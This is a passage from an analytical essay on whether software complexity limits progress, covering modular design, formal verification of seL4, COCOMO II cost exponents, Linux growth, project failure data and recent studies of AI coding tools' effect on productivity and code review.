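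Parnas defined a module as a work assignment for a programmer or a group, as Cunningham (2013) notes in *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas*, whereas most programmers would call it a unit of code. Dividing a program well therefore also reduces how much programmers need to communicate. Two teams have to agree on the *interface*, meaning the requests one module can make of another and the answers it gets, but they can otherwise mostly ignore each other.

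Parnas tested information hiding early on in a class project, which he describes in the slides *Modularization by Information Hiding*. He divided a program into five modules and the class into five groups of four. Each student wrote one module, so every module had four versions written to the same specification. Combining one version of each gives 4^5, or 1,024, possible programs. The class tested 25 of these and made them work, which Parnas called unprecedented. The project showed that people who shared only a specification could write interchangeable parts, though a student exercise is weak evidence about programs with millions of lines.

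Brooks agreed that precise interfaces were good design, but he initially thought that depending on people to define them perfectly was "a recipe for disaster", and that letting everyone see everything would expose the errors. His own five-foot workbook was evidence for Parnas's view. In the book's anniversary edition, twenty years later, he wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong.

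### Two watchmakers

Ten years before Parnas's paper, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had shown how much difference stable parts can make. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning them, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes units of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

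Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without one, which has a probability of 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. An unbroken run of *k* parts takes an average of (0.99^(−*k*) − 1)/0.01 placements, or about 2.3 million for a run of 1,000.

Hora needs 111 runs of ten, because he makes 100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself. Each run takes 10.6 placements on average, so the watch takes about 1,200. Without interruptions it would take 1,110, so the phone calls slow him only slightly.

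By this calculation Tempus needs about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon's figure was about 4,000, because he treated each of Hora's attempts as using about five parts. Interrupted attempts do use about five, but about nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten.

If the number of parts in a watch doubles to 2,000, Hora's work also roughly doubles, to about 2,350 placements. Tempus now needs about 54 billion, some 23,000 times as many as before. Their watches are equally complex, but the larger size adds far more work for Tempus because only Hora builds subassemblies that stay finished.

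Simon meant this partly as a point about evolution. He argued that a complex organism can evolve in a reasonable time if there are stable intermediate forms on the way, though he warned against taking his numbers seriously. This partly answers Lanier, because it suggests that the speed of evolution depends on an organism's structure as well as its complexity.

Hora, however, already has a working design and knows which parts belong together. Programmers often have to find that out while writing the program, and the customer may later ask for a change that affects several units. Information hiding gives programmers Hora's advantage only if their guesses about what will change are roughly right.

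### Where modules fail

Interfaces usually leave something out. Brooks gives an example from operating systems. A programmer runs into problems while writing a function that loads pieces of a program into memory, and makes it slower because statistics show that people will rarely need it. Meanwhile, a colleague is designing a major part of the system that depends on the function being fast. Even if the interface describes perfectly what the function does, the system fails because nobody wrote down how long it takes.

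A time limit for a whole system is hard to divide among its modules. Suppose a car's braking software must respond within 10 milliseconds, and it runs five modules one after another that take 2 milliseconds each. Adding a sixth breaks the limit, even though every module still meets its specification.

Security is worse, because an attacker can use effects that aren't described in any interface. For example, a module might check an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stop at the first mistake. Its answers are always correct, but it takes slightly longer when more of the letters at the start are right. An attacker who can measure the delay can find the letters one by one, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. Without timing information, the attacker might have to try all 209 billion or so possible passwords. Programmers can prevent this attack by making every check take equally long,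 but only if they know about the danger.

Some people infer a deeper limit from theorems about what computers can decide. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to practically any question about what programs do. So no tool can correctly report, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of fault.

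But programmers do not need to check every possible program. A loop that counts to ten will clearly stop. Mathematicians do not know whether a program that searches for an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) will stop, because they do not know whether such a number exists. Few useful programs depend on questions like that, and programmers who want a checkable program can avoid constructions the checker cannot handle.

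### Proving that a program is correct

The operating system kernel seL4 is the best-known demonstration that people can check a real program completely, and it shows how much work that takes. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and it divides memory and processor time among other programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia completed a proof that seL4's code, about 8,700 lines in the language C, does what a precise mathematical specification requires. They used a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every logical step.

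The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, about nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. Even if effort grew only in proportion to size, proving a program of 10 million lines correct would take about 23,000 person-years.

The seL4 kernel is a hard case for modular design because its designers kept it small by moving everything they could out of it, and what remained was closely interconnected. The work needed for later changes depended much more on what a change affected than on its length. Adding a function that combined a few existing ones took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. Another change affected under 5 per cent of the code but interfered with rules that the rest of the kernel relied on, and proving the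 kernel correct again took about a year of one person's work.

In 2009 the proof also depended on the compiler and the hardware working correctly, and it did not cover the small amount of code written directly in machine instructions. Brooks had raised a more general objection in 1986, when only a few substantial programs had been verified. He pointed out that even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, and he thought the hardest part of the job was arriving at a complete and consistent specification.

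AI may remove much of the labour of writing proofs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that it would make formal verification common, because language models were becoming good at writing proofs and the proof assistant rejects any that are wrong. A model can therefore fail many times without doing harm, as long as it eventually finds a valid proof. The evidence at the time was mixed. On Verina, a 2025 benchmark of 189 small programming tasks, the best general-purpose model tested produced fewer than 5 per cent of the required proofs at the first attempt. Those models are now well out of date, so the figure is more useful as a baseline than as a guide to what AI can do today.

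If proofs were easy to produce, large programs would be much safer to change, because the proof assistant would catch any side effect that the programmer had missed and the specification ruled out. But Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to the specification, where Brooks had already located it. Experts can state precisely what counts as correct for a kernel or a sorting program, but nobody has a complete specification for a word processor, and its users would probably disagree about what the specification should contain.

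## How much the cost rises with size

Even when good design saves programmers from checking every part of a program against every other part, a large program may take more effort per line than a small one. To find out, researchers have compared the effort that went into programs of different sizes. They usually express the result as a *scale exponent*, the number E in the rule that effort is proportional to size raised to the power E. If E is 1, effort per line is the same at every size. If E is 2, a program ten times as large takes a hundred times the effort, or ten times as much per line.

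### Estimates from finished projects

The best-known estimate comes from COCOMO II, a model that Barry Boehm and his colleagues at the University of Southern California developed to help managers forecast budgets. The formula is:

effort = 2.94 × size^E × adjustments

Effort is in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. The adjustments are multipliers for factors such as the programmers' experience and how reliable the program has to be, and they equal 1 for an average project. According to Softstar Systems, a company that sells estimating software, comments do not count as lines, and a whole "if-then-else" statement counts as one.

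Boehm's original 1981 model had fixed exponents of 1.05, 1.12 and 1.20 for three kinds of project. In *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* (1995), he and his colleagues let the exponent depend on how a project is run. A manager rates the project on five scales: how much it resembles earlier projects, how flexible its requirements are, how early the designers deal with the main risks, how well the people work together, and how mature the organisation's methods are. Each rating is worth a number of points, and the exponent is 0.91 plus the total divided by 100. *COCOMO Quick Reference* lists 6.20 points on the first scale for a project unlike anything the organisation has done before, and 1.24 for a very familiar one. The best possible rating on any scale is worth zero points.

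With all the other adjustments at their average values, the formula gives these results:

| Ratings | E | Effort for 100,000 lines | Effort for 10 million lines | Change in cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.91 | 16 person-years | 1,070 person-years | 0.66 times |
| Average | 1.10 | 39 person-years | 6,150 person-years | 1.58 times |
| Worst | 1.226 | 69 person-years | 19,600 person-years | 2.8 times |

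Under average conditions, a program 100 times as large takes about 58 per cent more effort per line, far less than the hundredfold increase that E = 2 would bring. Management matters more as programs grow. The worst-run project needs about four times as much effort as the best-run one at 100,000 lines, and 18 times as much at 10 million. A project that is unprecedented but otherwise average has an E of about 1.12, which raises its effort per line by about 77 per cent over the same range.

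These numbers are uncertain. Boehm's group had data on 161 projects, many of them from defence and aerospace contractors that supported the research. Most of the programs were far smaller than 10 million lines, so the right-hand side of the table is an extrapolation. The data were also too noisy to determine the formula on their own, so the group combined them with expert opinion. If the experts already believed that large projects cost more per line, the exponent partly reflects that belief. The group's 1997 version of the model started from 1.01, which ruled out any savings from size, but its 2000 version started from 0.91, which allowed them.

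### Whether large programs cost more per line at all

Some researchers have found the opposite of what COCOMO II assumes. Rajiv Banker and Chris Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, reported that productivity rose with size up to a point, which differed between organisations, and then fell. The initial rise is plausible because every project has some fixed costs, such as setting up the tools and learning what the customer wants, and a larger program spreads them over more lines. Barbara Kitchenham (2002) reviewed the dispute in *The Question of Scale Economies in Software* and found that researchers had reached conflicting conclusions from much the same data sets, largely because they had analysed them differently.

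Magne Jørgensen and Kitchenham (2012) later showed how easily this can happen. Suppose that size and effort vary equally widely across a group of projects, measured on logarithmic scales, and that the correlation between them is 0.85. Two researchers can apply a standard method to these same projects and get opposite results. If one uses size to predict effort, the exponent will be 0.85, so larger programs will appear to take less effort per line. If the other uses effort to predict size, size will grow as effort to the power 0.85. This implies that effort grows as size to the power 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so larger programs will appear to take more effort per line. Jørgensen and Kitchenham concluded that people should not use such regressions to decide the question.

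These comparisons also don't account for organisations choosing which projects to attempt. A company with weak programmers may never get the contract for a 10-million-line system, which would make large projects look more efficient than they would be if the same teams built both large and small systems. E is probably near 1, but nobody has established whether it is above or below 1 for a typical project. The evidence from finished projects doesn't support premise 2, that costs rise steeply.

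### From cost to pace

Critics like Lanier are more interested in how quickly a program can improve than in its total cost. If a fixed number of people work on one program, this rate follows from the scale exponent, E. Their total effort is proportional to both the time they have spent, *t*, and size^E, so size grows as *t*^(1/E). The amount they add each year is proportional to *t*^(1/E − 1).

For example, with E = 1.10, the amount added in year 30 is 10^(−0.091), or 81 per cent, of the amount added in year 3. The table gives this percentage for other exponents, and the factor by which the elapsed time must increase for the yearly additions to halve.

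| E | Yearly additions after ten times as long | Elapsed time before they halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 126 per cent | They never do |
| 1.10 | 81 per cent | 2,048 times as long |
| 1.226 | 65 per cent | 43 times as long |
| 2 | 32 per cent | 4 times as long |
| 3 | 22 per cent | 2.8 times as long |

At E = 1.10, a team would have to work for 2,048 years before its pace fell to half of what it was after one year. None of these exponents makes the pace halve at fixed intervals, as a literal inverse of Moore's law would.

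The last row comes from a model by the Polish computer scientist Władysław Turski. Lehman, whose work on IBM's software is discussed below, had collected the release histories of several large programs. *Reference Model for Smooth Growth of Software Systems* (Turski 1996) fits a curve to data of this kind. Turski assumed that each release gets the same effort, and that the difficulty of adding something is proportional to the square of the program's current size. If the size is *S*, the next release adds *e*/*S*², where *e* is a constant. The cube of the size then grows by about 3*e* with each release, so size grows as the cube root of the number of releases. After ten times as many releases, the program is only 2.15 times as large, and each release adds 22 per cent as much as it did before.

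Cost rises much faster with size in Turski's model than in COCOMO II, with the cost per line growing 10,000-fold between 100,000 lines and 10 million. The model cannot hold over that range, because if a 100,000-line program takes 39 person-years, a 10-million-line program would take 39 million, more than the whole software industry could supply in a year. It may still describe fairly well how the growth of one ageing program with a fixed staff slows over a few dozen releases.

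Work on an old program might slow down faster than COCOMO II suggests, partly because the formula describes separate projects that each start from nothing and then end. A team that keeps one program going also has to maintain everything it has already written. Belady and Lehman write in *The Characteristics of Large Systems* that 50 to 90 per cent of a large program's lifetime cost may come after its first release.

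Suppose a team has 50 people, each of whom can write 5,000 lines a year, but every 100,000 lines of existing code need one person working full time on repairs. These numbers are made up, but others would give the same pattern. At first the team adds 250,000 lines a year. At 2.5 million lines, half the team is doing repairs and the other half adds 125,000 lines a year. At 5 million lines, everyone is doing repairs. The yearly additions halve about every 14 years, so this is a true inverse of Moore's law, even though each line is no harder to write or maintain than the one before.

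However, this ceiling is a limit on this team, not on software in general. If the company hires another 50 people, the ceiling doubles to 10 million lines, and if better tools halve the time spent on repairs, it doubles again. A critic who argues that a large, well-funded project will hit a ceiling like this has to explain why the project won't hire more people or get better tools.

### Programs that slowed down

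Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman made the first serious attempt to measure how large programs change with age. They started with OS/360, the IBM operating system whose development Brooks had managed. Records of hours worked were hard to get and harder to compare, so they counted the modules programmers changed between successive releases and divided by the number of days.

Work on OS/360 proceeded at about 11 modules a day throughout the system's life. The rate stayed at about eight for a military stock-control system and about six for DOS, another IBM operating system. Belady and Lehman were surprised that the rate had not risen as programming languages and methods improved, or changed much when managers put more or fewer people on the work. The programs also grew more slowly as they aged, and in the two systems where Belady and Lehman checked, a typical change affected a growing share of the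 modules.

Together, these findings suggest that progress slows because the same sort of change involves more modules as a program grows. A team that handles 11 modules a day can finish an 11-module change in one day, but if the same sort of change later involves 44 modules, it takes four days. The team handles as many modules a day as before, but the program improves a quarter as fast.

A count of modules is a crude measure of work, though, because rewriting a module counts the same as correcting one character in it. Some graphs also showed no slowdown. When Belady and Lehman plotted the size of two systems against release number instead of date, growth was close to a straight line, whereas Turski's model predicts a curve.

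Belady and Lehman drew several "laws" from this work, and Lehman later extended the list to eight. The most relevant here is that a program's disorder increases with time "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". People often leave out that condition. Belady and Lehman recommended setting aside part of the budget for restructuring, but they expected the necessary share to keep growing until it became cheaper to throw the program away and write a new one.

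Later research supports the idea that badly structured code takes more work to change. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016) reviews studies that link structural complexity to more bugs and more maintenance work. One of them, a controlled experiment by Darcy and colleagues with professional programmers, found that when modules depended heavily on each other (high *coupling*), programs took less effort to maintain if the contents of each module belonged together more closely (greater *cohesion*). Two programs of the same length can therefore differ a lot in how hard they are to change.

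Banker, Kemerer and two colleagues (1993) estimated in *Software Complexity and Maintenance Costs* that complexity accounted for about a quarter of a large bank's spending on software maintenance, so tidier code could have saved at most about that much. Mens notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure complexity. Some of the more elaborate measures predicted problems less well than a count of lines of code.

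### Programs that did not

In 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu published *Evolution in Open Source Software*, a study of the Linux kernel. They had expected its growth to slow down as it got larger. Instead, it had been speeding up. They examined 96 releases between 1994 and 2000 and found that the number of lines, without comments and blank lines, was very close to

0.21*x*² + 252*x* + 90,055

where *x* is the number of days since version 1.0. By this formula, volunteers and companies were adding about 250 lines a day in March 1994 and more than 1,100 a day by January 2000.

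The Linux kernel kept growing quickly. Including comments and blank lines, it grew from 2.2 million lines in January 2000 to about 15 million in 2012 and about 40 million in early 2025, an average of around 1.1 million lines a year in the first period and 1.9 million in the second. In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* (2010), Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson examined more than 800 versions and found that the average function was becoming simpler, mainly because programmers kept adding small ones. The old, complicated functions may therefore have been as hard to work on as ever.

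Most of the growth came from drivers, the pieces of code that let the kernel use a particular printer, disk or graphics card. Drivers for different devices have very little to do with each other, so adding one is not much harder when the kernel already has thousands. The website Phoronix calculated in 2020 that the driver for AMD's graphics chips made up about a tenth of the kernel, and much of it consisted of lists of hardware settings that AMD had generated automatically instead of writing by hand.

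This is consistent with Belady and Lehman's account. They defined a large program by the variety of needs and activities it has to reflect, and explicitly not by its number of instructions. By that definition, the kernel has grown much less than its 40 million lines suggest.

Still, Linux is good evidence against a high exponent for whole systems. If a 100,000-line program needs 39 person-years and effort grows as the square of size, a 40-million-line program like Linux would need about 6 million person-years. Even if 2,000 people had worked full time on the kernel since Linus Torvalds began it in 1991, which is a generous assumption for most of that period, the total would be under 70,000. COCOMO II with an E of 1.10 gives about 28,000. So designers have avoided almost all of the possible interactions, at least in a program that divides up as easily as Linux.

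A program can also grow faster even as each change takes more work, because successful projects attract more people. If ten programmers add 10,000 lines a year to a program and 40 programmers later add 20,000 a year, the program is growing twice as fast, but each programmer is adding half as many lines on average. Godfrey and Tu had no record of the hours people worked.

The number of changes per developer gives a rough check on whether changes take more effort as a program grows. In early 2005, a Linux kernel release contained around 4,000 changes by more than 400 developers, according to the Linux Foundation. Version 5.8, in 2020, contained over 16,000 changes by nearly 2,000 developers, according to the news site LWN.net. Both releases had between eight and ten changes per developer, although the kernel had become about four times as large. These figures show no steep rise in the effort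 per change, but they can't rule out a gentle one. Many of the developers contribute only once, and a "change" may be one line or a thousand.

Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2023), in *Are We Speeding Up or Slowing Down?*, looked for a slowdown more directly. They collected 283,235 code reviews, in which programmers check a colleague's change before adding it to the program, from four open-source projects: the 3D graphics program Blender, the operating system FreeBSD, the compiler project LLVM and the web browser developer Mozilla. The records covered about seven years per project on average. They measured how long a change took to get its first response, to be accepted, and to go into the program.

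The programs grew by between 3 and 17 per cent a year, but the reviews didn't get slower. For three of the projects, waiting times stayed about the same or fell slightly, and for Blender they varied with no clear trend. At LLVM, the typical time from submitting a change to merging it fell by about half a minute a month. Kudrjavets and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that growing familiarity with the code and better tools might have made up for the greater size. They also suggested that reviewers may do reviews when they find the time, whatever the size of the program.

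That last explanation seriously weakens the study as evidence against premise 2. Waiting time doesn't measure effort, because a programmer might spend two weeks instead of one preparing a change, and the review would still start only when the change was ready. The programs also grew too little to reveal a small effect. At 17 per cent a year, a program becomes 3.5 times as large in eight years, and an E of 1.10 would raise its cost per line by only 13 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, the rise would be between 2 and 3 per cent. But under Turski's assumptions, the difficulty of an addition would have increased about twelvefold in the fastest-growing project. It is hard to believe that an increase that large would not have shown up in the reviews.

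### What lines of code leave out

All of these figures depend on counting lines or modules, but a program's size does not measure its usefulness. A programmer who replaces 5,000 clumsy lines with 500 clear ones has improved the program, yet the growth histories count the change as lost progress. A manager who rewards people for writing more lines will probably get longer programs, and line counts mean even less now that AI tools can produce code with little effort.

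This objection supports both sides. Programmers who move to a more powerful language can do the same job in fewer lines. Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, estimated that one function point (a unit based on the inputs, outputs and files a program handles) takes about 128 lines of C but only about 53 of Java. A program rewritten from C to Java might therefore shrink by more than half. If its developers then write the same number of lines a year as before, they add more than twice as much functionality a year.

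However, later lines may be worth less than earlier ones. The first 10,000 lines of a word processor let people type, save and print, while the last 10,000 might only add another way to draw a table. If a program's value grew as the square root of its length, a program with a hundred times as many lines would be worth only ten times as much, even if the cost per line stayed the same. Users would experience that as a slowdown, and it may be part of what bothered Lanier. But this pattern depends on what word processors are for. If a brain emulation needs all of its parts before it works at all, its value would grow very differently with length.

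### Lanier's ceiling

Second-hand accounts, such as the blog post *Jaron Lanier tells coders to start from scratch*, sometimes attribute a ceiling of 30 million lines to Lanier. But the passage that post quotes is about computer files and contains no number. Lanier's figure in the 2003 interview that Sky Lemon quoted was 10 million. The larger number may come from a later interview, also on Sun Microsystems' website, with the Sun engineer Victoria Livschitz. Its introduction, which OSnews reproduced, mentions the difficulty of writing bug-free programs of more than 20 to 30 million lines.

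Both versions are wrong as predictions about size. Windows XP (2001) had around 40 million lines by most accounts, so programmers had passed Lanier's limit before he stated it. The Linux kernel is now about four times that limit. Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg (2016) reported in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* that Google kept about two billion lines in one repository shared by some 25,000 of its developers.

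But it's not obvious that Google's two billion lines are a single program. One reader who replied to Sky Lemon pointed out that anyone could link two 10-million-line programs to get one of 20 million lines. Another said that many applications were already well over the limit if you counted the operating system and database they ran on, but that nobody had to worry about it because other people maintained those. Both replies are fair, and they show that a line count means little without some idea of how the lines depend on one another.

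Belady and Lehman called a set of programs a collection if the programs serve a common purpose but do not communicate while they run, and they did not expect a collection to behave like a large system. Programs that share a database do form a system, because a change in the data can affect all of them. By that standard, much of Google's code is a collection, but Windows XP was mostly a system, so the ceiling fails even on a strict reading.

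Lanier's choice of 10 million lines as the point where software stops being possible seems to have no basis in either reliability or usefulness. He could answer that he meant programs that work reliably, and Windows XP did have bugs. But if programs must be completely reliable, 10 million lines is far too high a limit, since the proof for the seL4 kernel covered only about 8,700. Windows XP was also useful enough that hundreds of millions of people used it.

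### Large projects that fail

Lanier gave no figures in his 2003 essay for the claim that giant software projects were failing more and more often, but he could have used some from W. Wayt Gibbs's 1994 *Scientific American* article, *Software's Chronic Crisis*. Gibbs reported that developers cancelled two large systems for every six that went into operation. The average project took 50% longer than planned, and larger ones generally did worse. His main example was Denver's new airport, which could not open because the software for its $193 million baggage system did not work. The delay was costing the city $1.1 million a day.

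The most widely quoted numbers come from the Standish Group, a consulting firm. In its 1994 survey, *The CHAOS Report*, managers said that only 16 per cent of their projects had finished on time, on budget and with all the planned features. They had cancelled 31 per cent, and the rest were late, over budget or missing planned features.

Standish repeated the survey and found the opposite of the trend Lanier described. The share of projects that failed outright fell from 31 per cent in 1994 to 15 per cent in 2002, the year before Lanier's essay. In 2012 it was 18 per cent, and the share that succeeded had risen to 39 per cent. Projects may have become smaller over this period, which would make the improvement partly an illusion. Even so, the best-known source on software failure does not support the idea that failure was increasing precipitously.

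Standish's original survey is also a poor source. Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold's *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (2006) found that its average overrun of 89 per cent, often misquoted as 189 per cent, was far above the roughly one third that other surveys of the period suggested. Standish had asked executives for stories of failure, so it may well have heard about an unusual number of them. It did not publish enough about its methods for anyone to check.

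Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef (2010) made a different criticism in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*. Standish judged each project against its original estimate. A company that doubles its estimates will therefore have many more successes without getting better at writing software. A project that costs 20 per cent more than planned but earns back its cost ten times over counts as a disappointment.

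Larger projects do much worse in these surveys. Standish reported in 2013 that 76 per cent of projects with labour costs under $1 million succeeded, compared with 10 per cent of those over $10 million. This gap could arise even if larger programs cost no more per line, so it is not strong support for premise 2. Suppose a project consists of separate tasks, each with a 95 per cent chance of being on time, and the whole project is late if any one of them is. The project has a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time if it has ten tasks, but only a 0.6 per cent chance if it has a hundred equally easy ones.

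Large projects also cost more because they fail more often. COCOMO II's data came from finished projects, so they leave out the money spent on abandoned ones. In the same 2013 report, Standish put the failure rate at 4 per cent for small projects and 38 per cent for large ones. If a failed project uses up its whole budget and someone then has to start again, each finished small project costs 1/0.96, or 1.04, times its budget, and each finished large one costs 1/0.62, or 1.61, times its budget. Failure would then raise the cost of large programs by about 55 per cent relative to small ones, on top of whatever the scale exponent adds. The true figure is probably lower, because managers often cancel a project before it has spent its whole budget.

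Averages are a poor guide to what one large project will cost. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 projects and found an average cost overrun of 27 per cent. But one project in six overran by an average of 200 per cent. Those projects alone contribute 33 percentage points to the overall average, more than the full 27, so the others must have come in about 8 per cent under budget on average.

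Flyvbjerg, Budzier and four colleagues (2022) later examined 5,392 projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*. They found that overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. They proposed that this happens because a problem in one component can cause problems in the components that depend on it, and a computer simulation of such chain reactions produced the same pattern. Changes spread in a similar way from module to module through a badly divided program.

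Furukawa's distinction between the average difficulty of changes and their predictability is also useful for whole projects. The evidence that average cost per line rises steeply with size is weak, but there is much better evidence that large projects can go very badly wrong. A company that runs a thousand projects can absorb a few disasters, but someone planning a single enormous program, of a kind nobody has written before, has to budget for the possibility that it will be a disaster.

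## Whether programmers have become more productive

Rising effort per line matters less if programmers become more productive. By COCOMO II's formula for an average project, a program 100 times as large takes about 158 times the effort, so a team of the same size would have to be 158 times as productive to write it in the same time. If productivity doubles every six years, as Yannis's law states, that takes 44 years, while hardware that doubles every two years improves a hundredfold in 13. Premise 3, that tools improve too slowly, could therefore hold even though programmers have kept getting more productive.

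The best-known forecast on this question is still Brooks's from 1986, that no single invention would make programmers ten times more productive within a decade. He also thought programmers could never expect to double their productivity every two years. In 1995 he concluded that his forecast about single inventions was holding, and no obvious counterexample appeared before the decade ended. The forecast was fairly safe, though, because even Yannis's law, proposed by an enthusiast, gives only a 3.2-fold gain in ten years from all causes together, and a tenfold gain in 20.

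### What the long-run figures show

Comparing programmers across decades requires a unit of output that means the same thing throughout. Lines of code fail this test, as the comparison of C and Java showed. Function points, which don't depend on a program's length, come closer. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity over Time* (Premraj et al., 2005) used them to study more than 600 projects by Finnish companies since 1978. Productivity rose markedly over the whole period, but unevenly, with weaker improvement from the 1990s on.

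The companies were not a random sample, and firms that keep careful records may be better run than most. But function points don't measure everything programmers achieve. An order form counts the same whether ten clerks use it in one office or ten million people use it on their phones, though the second version has to handle attackers, slow connections and several languages. If customers came to expect more from each form, the Finnish figures understate the gain in productivity.

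If the price of a given program falls relative to programmers' pay, the program presumably takes less work to make. Official price indices are of limited use for measuring this, because software that a company writes for itself, such as a payroll system, is never sold and so has no price. Parker and Grimm (2000) explain how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis handled this when it began counting software as investment in 1999. For programs that companies wrote for themselves, the bureau based its index on the cost of the inputs, mainly programmers' pay, which amounts to assuming that productivity never changes. For software that contractors wrote to order, it gave that same index a weight of 75 per cent and the index for packaged software 25 per cent. Either index is therefore weak evidence of stagnation, because it mostly reflects this assumption.

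Packaged software has market prices, but they depend heavily on how many customers share the cost. A firm that sells a program to ten million people instead of one million can cut the price by up to 90% without its programmers working any faster.

These sources are poor, but the limited evidence they offer agrees with Brooks. They show no sign that productivity has fallen or that it has come close to doubling every two years.

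### Code that other people have written

Much of the gain since the 1980s has come from reusing code that other people wrote. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) recalls building the first version of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, alone in one year. Bun executes JavaScript with JavaScriptCore, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, and it also contains SQLite, a database, and BoringSSL, Google's encryption library. Large teams had worked on these for years, and Sumner could use them for free.

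Suppose a programmer writes 1,000 lines that call on libraries, and would have had to write 20,000 lines without them. COCOMO II's average formula gives about three person-months for the short program and 79 for the long one, so reuse has made her 27 times as productive. A manager who counts lines will see no improvement, and may even think the programmer has become slower, because she spent part of her time reading manuals.

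Brooks expected programmers to make their largest gains by reusing existing software, so the gains from reuse do not contradict him. They also came gradually, as people published more libraries and the internet made them easy to find. For common kinds of software, the total gain may well be more than tenfold. An online shop, for example, consists mostly of parts that thousands of other shops have already needed, such as a payment form and a stock list.

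A critic like Lanier can accept all this and still point out that reusing code helps least with new kinds of programs. The first people to write one can use existing database and graphics code, but they still have to write the parts that are new.

### Trials of AI coding tools

Since 2022 programmers have also had AI tools that write code for them. The early ones suggested how to finish the line a programmer was typing. The newer ones, called *agents*, take an instruction, edit the files, run the program and try again if it fails.

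METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial between February and June 2025. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

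That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial needed 18 per cent less time with AI this time, and the 47 newcomers needed 4 per cent less. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, since both confidence intervals extend to a 9 per cent increase in time.

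METR itself considers these numbers unreliable. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true saving was probably larger.

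*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized software company, gives a better idea of what happens over a longer period. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output by the number of *pull requests* that each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change that somebody normally reviews before it goes into the program. The study uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

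The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent. Two other methods gave increases of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate the effect because they attribute too much of the steep rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI.

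The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise the count, as people may do when a count becomes a target. They also weren't just doing more tidying up, since they submitted 2.1 times as many new features per person and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The rise in bug fixes is less encouraging than it sounds, because nobody could tell how many of the bugs were in code that AI had recently written.

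Spending on Claude Code, the agent the company mainly used, also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The later figure is still only about $10,000 a year, a small fraction of a programmer's salary, but spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Reviewing was the harder problem. The company's developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. Reviewers coped by looking less closely and leaving more to machines. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

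Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But people undo a change only when they notice a problem with it, so these figures would not reflect code that works today but will be very hard to modify in five years.

### Why twice the code is not twice the software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because some developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. They measured output at several stages, from lines of code to *releases*, the numbered versions that developers publish for others to use. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a small bundle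 of changes that a programmer saves together.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
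| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

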